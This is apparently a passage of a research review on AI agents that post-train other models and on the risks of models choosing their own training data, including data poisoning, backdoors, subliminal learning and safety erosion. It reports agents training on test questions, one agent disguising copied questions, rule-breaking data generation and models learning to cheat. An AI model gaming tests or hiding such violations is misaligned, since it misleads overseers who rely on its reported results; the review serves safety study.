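The rise from 0% to 37.3% probably overstates what the model learned. A model that solves 10% of problems would fail all 20 about 12% of the time, so the true starting score may have been above 0%. Base models also lose many points by answering in the wrong format. The four base models averaged 12.8% on HumanEval with the standard prompt and 31.5% with a few worked examples added.

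### Results in March 2026

The best agent in the March paper was Claude Opus 4.6, with an overall score of 23.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were close behind, at 21.6% and 21.4%, and repeated runs varied enough that their order could be chance. These are the average percentages across the four base models:

| Test | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
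|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap to the official versions, and more than a third of that came from the function-calling test. On the other six tests, its training closed an average of 27% of the gap, while putting examples in the prompt closed 28% without training. Much of what the agents taught was therefore probably how to present an answer. On GPQA, Opus 4.6 only brought the models up to the 25% that random guessing would give. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% overall just by teaching models to follow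 instructions and format their answers.

In a few cases, models trained by agents scored higher than the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent-trained SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31%. The agents trained for a single test, while the official versions have to do many things well. The 89% result should be treated with some caution, because other function-calling runs by GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rules by training on test questions.

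An agent's score also depends on the program that runs the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. More time helped only some agents. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and several others usually stopped working within three. The researchers tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before ten.

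### Sticking to the first plan

Agents rarely changed their strategy during the 1,338 PostTrainBench runs that Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. The researchers counted a switch of training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy. They counted changes to the learning rate, the data's format or the code as execution.

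Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 74 times out of 3,557, or 2.1%. The first strategy depended more on which agent was used than on the task. Claude Code usually fine-tuned all of a model's weights, while Codex usually trained a small set of added weights. Lim and colleagues could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the runs, about two thirds, though they call the agents reliable at execution.

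To find out why agents kept to their first plan, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 more help with Qwen3-1.7B. It got a journal of past experiments, a library of advice on training software, and a second agent that diagnosed problems with each trained model. The average score on GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME rose from 33.3% to 48.6%, compared with 62.8% for the official model. But Opus still kept to its plan, following all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, it wrote a reinforcement learning script, as the second agent had suggested, but never ran it.

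Human advice before training changed which strategy the agent used, but the agent then kept to the new strategy just as firmly. Advice in the middle of a run worked better. For each test, the researchers took a partly trained model from one run and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative. All three runs ended with higher scores than when the original runs continued unchanged, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only told the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

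People chose both when to switch and what to switch to, so they may have supplied good judgement about training as well as the decision to change. The experiment also had only three runs. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, gave erratic results or trained on the test, so it isn't clear whether the newest agents are as reluctant to change plans.

### TrainExplorer

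*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system built to make agents try more strategies. All its agents run on GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model:

1. A planning agent searches a library of over 300 research papers and lists methods for preparing data and training that suit the task.
2. An "idea" agent picks one of the earlier experiments and proposes a single change to it, such as a different way of selecting data.
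3. A "builder" agent writes the code for that change, keeps everything else the same and runs the training.
4. A "critic" agent compares the new model's score and answers with those of the earlier one, and records what the change seems to have done.
5. The last three steps repeat until the ten hours run out.

Making one change at a time shows which changes help. Suppose adding worked reasoning to the data raises a score by 5 points, while packing several examples into each training sequence lowers it by 3. An agent that makes both changes at once sees a gain of 2 points and may keep both.

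The paper compares TrainExplorer with other systems on PostTrainBench. Meta-Train is a simpler loop that proposes, trains and evaluates. ANDES gives an agent a tool for generating varied training data, and AutoTrainess supplies the packaged human expertise mentioned earlier.

| System | Language model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Official versions | – | 51.1% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
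| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| ANDES | GLM-4.7 | 33.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| Meta-Train | GLM-5.2 | 32.9% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7% |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 26.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 19.0% |
| Base models | – | 7.5% |

TrainExplorer beat Claude Code by 7.3 points when both used the same language model. Its trained models averaged 78.5% on GSM8K and 59.0% on HumanEval, probably too high for better formatting alone to explain. They also beat the official versions on function calling, 92% to 85%. They were furthest behind on creative writing, where they scored 34.7% against 70.2%, and closed the smallest share of the gap on AIME, where they scored 11.4% against 29.2%.

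Better language models raised scores too. In Codex, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol added 17 points, far more than TrainExplorer's design did. But ANDES, which used an older model with a good tool for making data, roughly matched Claude Code with Opus 4.8. This suggests that data quality explains much of the difference between these systems, although the ANDES score comes from that system's own paper.

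These scores aren't comparable with those from other versions of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 in Codex, for example, has slightly different scores in the March paper and in *TrainExplorer*, whose figures appear to be from version 1.1. Version 1.2 came out on 30 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly led it in November with 43.8%.

### Planning and single changes

To see which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed each in turn, using only Qwen3-1.7B:

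| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 37.8% |
| Several changes at a time | 34.2% |
| No planning from research papers | 32.5% |
| Meta-Train, for comparison | 35.0% |

Both parts seem to help, planning more than the other, but neither beat Meta-Train on its own. An agent with a list of good methods may gain little from it if it can't tell which ones worked, and careful comparisons may not help much if the agent tries only a narrow set of ideas.

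The differences are small enough to treat with caution. Overall scores in the March paper varied by up to 4.5 points between runs, even when averaged over four base models, and this experiment used only one. About a quarter of planning's apparent benefit came from AIME, which has 30 problems and a large weight. The AIME score rose from 1.1% to 6.7%, a gain of fewer than two problems.

There is better evidence that TrainExplorer explores more widely. It changed its training objective or data source between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. The 9.5% is higher than the 2.1% that Lim and colleagues found, but the two figures come from different runs and use different definitions. TrainExplorer also kept improving for longer. In one comparison on AIME, its best score rose from 13.3% after five hours to 33.3% after ten, while Claude Code and Meta-Train did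 not improve in the second five hours.

### Building a reinforcement-learning loop

Agents on PostTrainBench relied almost entirely on fine-tuning. In the March results, only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after a round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 tried it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. Fine-tuning needs only a file of examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs a system that repeatedly collects the model's attempts, scores them and updates the weights.

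*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build such a system. Its six tasks range from training a model on a fixed set of problems with a rule-based check to training one that acts in a changing environment and learns from the results. The researchers tried five agent programs and six language models.

The most striking success was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that a model carries out through text commands. One agent fine-tuned a model on examples, then trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization on new attempts at the tasks. The model's success rate rose from about 6% to 93%. On DeepSearchQA, which tests searching for information, the best gain was 2.75 points, small enough to be noise.

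Reinforcement learning produced the best final model only on ALFWorld. On the other tasks, fine-tuning did better within the fixed budget, so the agents' preference for fine-tuning on PostTrainBench may often have been sensible. Results also depended heavily on the language model running the agent. Switching models within the same program changed the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. The revised version of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* adds that outcomes differed greatly between single runs, and concludes that agents rarely build stable reinforcement learning.

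### Whose data, and whose improvement?

The data in these experiments don't meet the earlier definition of self-acquired, because the agent trains a different and usually much weaker model. The experiments test whether an agent can do the work of an acquisition loop, but not whether the agent itself would improve by doing it.

That difference matters because a small model can gain a lot from existing data. The agents found public collections of programming and function-calling exercises, some written by stronger models. PostTrainBench forbids agents from generating training data with the OpenAI account supplied for scoring, but it allows them to download text that another model wrote earlier. Some of the improvement is therefore probably distillation. An agent training a copy of itself would find fewer useful examples from stronger models, and none if it were already the strongest model available.

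The agents also had an unusually clear goal. An acquisition loop normally has to identify what the model lacks, but PostTrainBench specifies the test and supplies a script that scores the model on it. The agent can try a dozen versions and submit the one with the highest score. TrainExplorer chooses its final model this way, then evaluates it three more times. The repeats reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but they can't remove the advantage of having chosen the model by its score on the same questions.

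When an agent knows the test, it can also be hard to distinguish finding gaps from cheating. In some runs, Opus 4.6 looked at which function-calling questions the model had failed and wrote training examples for those patterns of error. Rank and colleagues counted this as contamination because the same questions were used for the final score. With separate practice questions, this would be a sensible way to choose data, and ALAS is designed to work that way.

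A stronger experiment would give an agent a broad subject, let it write or find its own practice tests, and have it train a copy of itself. The researchers would score the copy on hidden questions, including some from other subjects to detect forgetting. They would also need to train a second copy on the same amount of ordinary data to see whether the agent's choices had helped.

An AI agent in a laboratory may save engineers time by writing training code or fixing a crashed run, yet have no part in choosing what the next model learns. Rank and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the model sped up some research tasks but could not replace an entry-level researcher. That finding is about research work in general and doesn't show who chose the training data. Even when models write much of the data, as they did for *K2-Horizon*, people may still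 decide what it contains.

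## What can go wrong when a model chooses its own training data, and how can it be checked?

A model that chooses its own training data can absorb false facts, unwanted habits or leaked test answers without anyone noticing. It can also lose some of its safety training even when every example looks harmless, which is the problem with the strongest evidence. Safety tests after every round of training can reveal this loss if someone compares the results with the original model's as well as the previous round's.

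Developers can read a fixed dataset before training, but they can't read the next batch in an acquisition loop in advance, so checking every example would mean halting each round. R-Zero's proposer writes 8,000 problems a round, which would take one person 133 hours to check at a minute each. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adds that the common safeguard of mixing safety examples into developer-prepared data becomes harder to use. Reading every example still wouldn't be enough, because some of the damage comes from examples that look fine.

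### False and planted web pages

A loop that searches the web can train on a page that is wrong, or on one that somebody wrote to change how models behave. Planting such text is called data poisoning. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on it. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the pre-training data. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish when they saw a particular phrase. A hidden behaviour triggered this way is called a backdoor.

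With 100 documents the backdoor didn't work reliably, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so success depended on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more harmful behaviours harder to plant. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The experiment concerned pre-training, but the full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what an acquisition loop does. Loops may be more exposed than these models were, because they can train on very little data.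 The first round of ALAS on Python used only about 100 questions and answers, so one bad page could have supplied several of them.

Models seem to be poor at recognising bad sources. Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 samples of software with malicious code hidden inside. The best of six language models refused to use 7.3% of them. When explicitly told to check for safety, the same model refused 69%. The samples were tools, not training documents, but a model that screens web pages for its own training relies on the same kind of judgement. ALAS requests several independent sources for each topic and can block sites known to be unreliable, but Atreja doesn't report how many errors these measures stop.

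### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

A model can also acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). In a typical experiment, a teacher model is prompted with a statement that it loves cats, then writes sequences of numbers. A program discards anything that isn't a number. A student model then trains on the remaining numbers without the prompt, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

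A student model can pick up a teacher's preference by training on digits the teacher wrote, probably because the two usually start from the same weights. The prompt that gives the teacher its preference also slightly shifts its probabilities for many tokens, including digits. When the student learns to reproduce those digits, its weights change in a way that also gives it the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which the effect depended on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed the effect.

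This matters for acquisition loops because the teacher is often the same model as the student, from one round earlier. An unwanted trait that appears in one round may reach the next even if a filter removes every visible sign of it from the data.

The trait can be more serious than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess game that a model could win only by tampering with it. They altered a teacher so that it tried to cheat every time, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating habit. But the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Ordinary training on text would probably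 have less effect, but self-distillation also trains on token probabilities.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, it appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but not when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) matched the one from training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The students in *Beyond Owls* also used LoRA, so that paper doesn't settle the disagreement. Even if Nief and colleagues are right, LoRA is common enough that the effect could matter in practice.

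A judge model may pass a trait to a student through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and one in the middle of their range changes the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Using a judge from another family may therefore be a simple precaution for systems such as SearchMaster, where a copy of the starting model checks the solver's work. This precaution isn't complete, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites evidence that traits can pass between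 different models when the training questions are broad.

### Losing safety training

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with a crime. Self-training can unintentionally weaken this tendency to refuse. Shao and colleagues tested models before and after several kinds of self-training, including Absolute Zero, and every one scored worse on safety afterwards. When they repeated Absolute Zero's training and tested the model every ten steps, its safety fell gradually over the 200 steps, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that operates a computer avoided phishing sites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

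The likely reason is that the loop rewards correct answers but doesn't measure refusals. An update that makes the model more willing to complete whatever it is given can earn a higher reward, and the loss of caution carries no penalty. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. Its agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience, and the main cause was experience of carrying out tasks. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) applies reasoning much like the data-processing argument to safety, and concludes that nothing in a closed loop can move a model back towards a safety standard.

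Some of the Absolute Zero models began as base models, which had little safety training to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started from three small instruction-tuned models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, they refused about 70% to 75%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

The largest drop in safety comes from self-distillation. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own responses to harmful requests, which at first were refusals or other safe answers. The copy of the model acting as teacher also saw a harmless, unrelated remark. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, Phi-4 14B's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3 14B's rose from 31% to 97%. The models' scores in maths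 and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tracked only those would have seen no problem.

These figures are close to a worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results for each model from the point in training when it was most harmful. Training on specially selected harmless prompts caused the change, but training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not. A more realistic version, in which a simulated user praised the model's refusals, raised compliance from 31% to as much as 64%. The effect was stronger in larger models.

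*SEABench* (2026) found a smaller change when it compared agents that had improved themselves with agents that hadn't. Each group made 3,435 attempts at difficult tasks. The self-improved agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%), and the others had 833 (24%).

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination with test questions raises a model's score even if the model hasn't improved, and the effect can be temporarily hidden. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* added maths and programming test questions to the early part of a long training run. By the end of the run, the advantage on those tests had nearly disappeared, but fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on data without the test questions brought it back. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also raised them on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so part of that gain was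 probably real. A model in an acquisition loop could therefore pass a contamination check in one round and have an inflated score a few rounds later.

Agents that prepare training data don't reliably keep test questions out of it, even when the rules forbid including them. Rank and colleagues added more agents to PostTrainBench in a later round of testing, and the model that checks for violations flagged contamination 23 times across five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The checking model can raise false alarms and miss violations, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

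Some of the agents trained on the test directly, and others copied its questions into the data they were writing. A few cases look accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on function-calling test questions that a public website mislabels as training data. Opus 4.6 downloaded a programming collection that includes problems derived from HumanEval. A loop that gathers material from the web could easily pick up test questions in the same way.

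### Drift and deliberate steering

The loss of safety training looks like drift. Shao and colleagues define misevolution as an unintended result, and a reward that ignores safety is enough to explain the loss. Deliberate steering would require the model to choose or write examples in order to change, or protect, how its later versions behave.

The closest evidence comes from PostTrainBench, where some agents seem to have broken the rules knowingly. Comments in their code described the training data as exact test questions, and Opus 4.6 tried to disguise questions it had copied. But these agents were trying to raise the score of a different model, and nothing suggests they were protecting their own values. Another violation looked deliberate but may not have been. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate data with OpenAI's service, then did so about four and a half hours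 later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context.

Gasteiger and colleagues (2025) found that models can deliberately do poor machine-learning research without simple monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that any model would do so to influence its own training. An experiment could distinguish unintended drift from deliberate steering by telling only some copies of a model that their choices will become training data. Drift should be the same in both groups, while steering should appear mainly in the copies that were told.

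### The ALAS acceptance rule

The simplest protection is to reject an update that makes the model worse. ALAS replaces its current model with a newly trained one only if

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{current}} \ge \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad G_{\text{current}} - G_{\text{new}} \le \rho$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on held-out questions and $G$ is accuracy on a guarded topic, such as the basics of the subject. The second condition applies to each guarded topic separately. The required gain $\gamma$ is one percentage point by default, and the developer sets the permitted loss $\rho$. If the new model fails, the system keeps the old one and plans more work on the weak topics.

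A one-point gain is an easy threshold to meet on a short test. The Python test had 50 questions, each worth two points, so one extra correct answer is enough. Suppose an update teaches the model nothing, but the results on ten questions change, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The score will still rise 38% of the time.

The limit on losses has a different weakness, because it applies to one round at a time. Suppose $\rho$ is 2 points, the model starts at 95% on a guarded topic, and every round costs it 1.5 points there while adding a point elsewhere:

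| Round | Accuracy on the guarded topic | Loss in this round | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 92.0% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 90.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 80.0% | 1.5 points | 15 points |

Every round passes. In general, $n$ accepted rounds can lose up to $n\rho$ points. On a single subject the number of rounds is limited, since accuracy can't keep rising by a point forever, but a loop that moves on to new subjects has fresh room for gains each time. The remedy is a second limit that compares each new model with the original:

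$$G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{new}} \le \rho_{\text{total}}$$

With $\rho_{\text{total}}$ at 4 points, the third model in the table would fail.

Real losses can be this gradual. In the models that Liu, Fu and Ho trained, the refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points over the first 200 steps, or about one point every ten steps. A 2-point limit applied every ten steps would probably have allowed most of that decline. On their test of 520 harmful requests, a one-point drop is about five answers, which is hard to tell from chance.

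The rule also protects only what the developer thinks to guard. The self-distilled models that began complying with harmful requests kept their maths scores, so they could have passed a rule that guarded only maths. Atreja compares ALAS with versions that lack web research or preference training, but not with one that lacks this rule, so the rule's practical value is unknown.

### Other checks

A test remains trustworthy only if it stays out of the training loop. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this rule strictly. It finds failures, writes corrections and trains on one set of tasks, then reports results on another set that plays no part in those steps. A test that developers use to accept or reject every update is partly inside the loop, as is the test used to choose TrainExplorer's final model. Developers who rely on such a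 test also need another one that they use rarely.

Safety tests should run after every round, because the change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent that learned by adding to its memory. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The agent's weights never changed, so this wasn't self-acquired data. But a model that trains on such experiences could store the same bad lesson in its weights. Ordinary training statistics are a poor substitute for these tests, since they showed no sign of the decline that Wang and colleagues measured.

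People who review a sample of the data are much more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If 80 of 8,000 examples are bad, a random 5% sample will miss all of them only about 2% of the time. If only 10 are bad, it will miss them all about 60% of the time. A reviewer would also see nothing wrong with the number sequences in subliminal learning. In ALAS, people check a 5% sample, but apparently of the automatic judge's grades, not the training examples.

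Once somebody has found a problem, a developer can use records of where each example came from, such as the web addresses that ALAS stores, to work out which round first used a bad source and return to the weights from before that round. For text that a model wrote itself, the records would give the version of the model, the prompt and the round. Returning to the earlier weights removes all the damage, but also everything useful that the model has learned since. Repairing the current model preserves more but may not work as well. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training after self-training, which raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

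Liu, Fu and Ho tried to prevent this damage during self-training by penalising changes to the internal features most responsible for refusals, which were less than 2% of the total. They report that this preserved safety better than adding a safety score to the reward, with little loss of capability. Protection against subliminal learning is less advanced. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing it require developers to know which trait they are looking for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to detect a trait after training from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

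### Disclosure rules

Disclosure laws give much less detail than any of these checks. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, from July 2025, has separate headings for web-scraped, user and synthetic data. Outsiders could learn from the summary that a model had trained on synthetic text, but not what a particular round of training contained. The headings also don't separate data that developers chose from data that the model chose, so a page that a model found for itself would count as scraped data.
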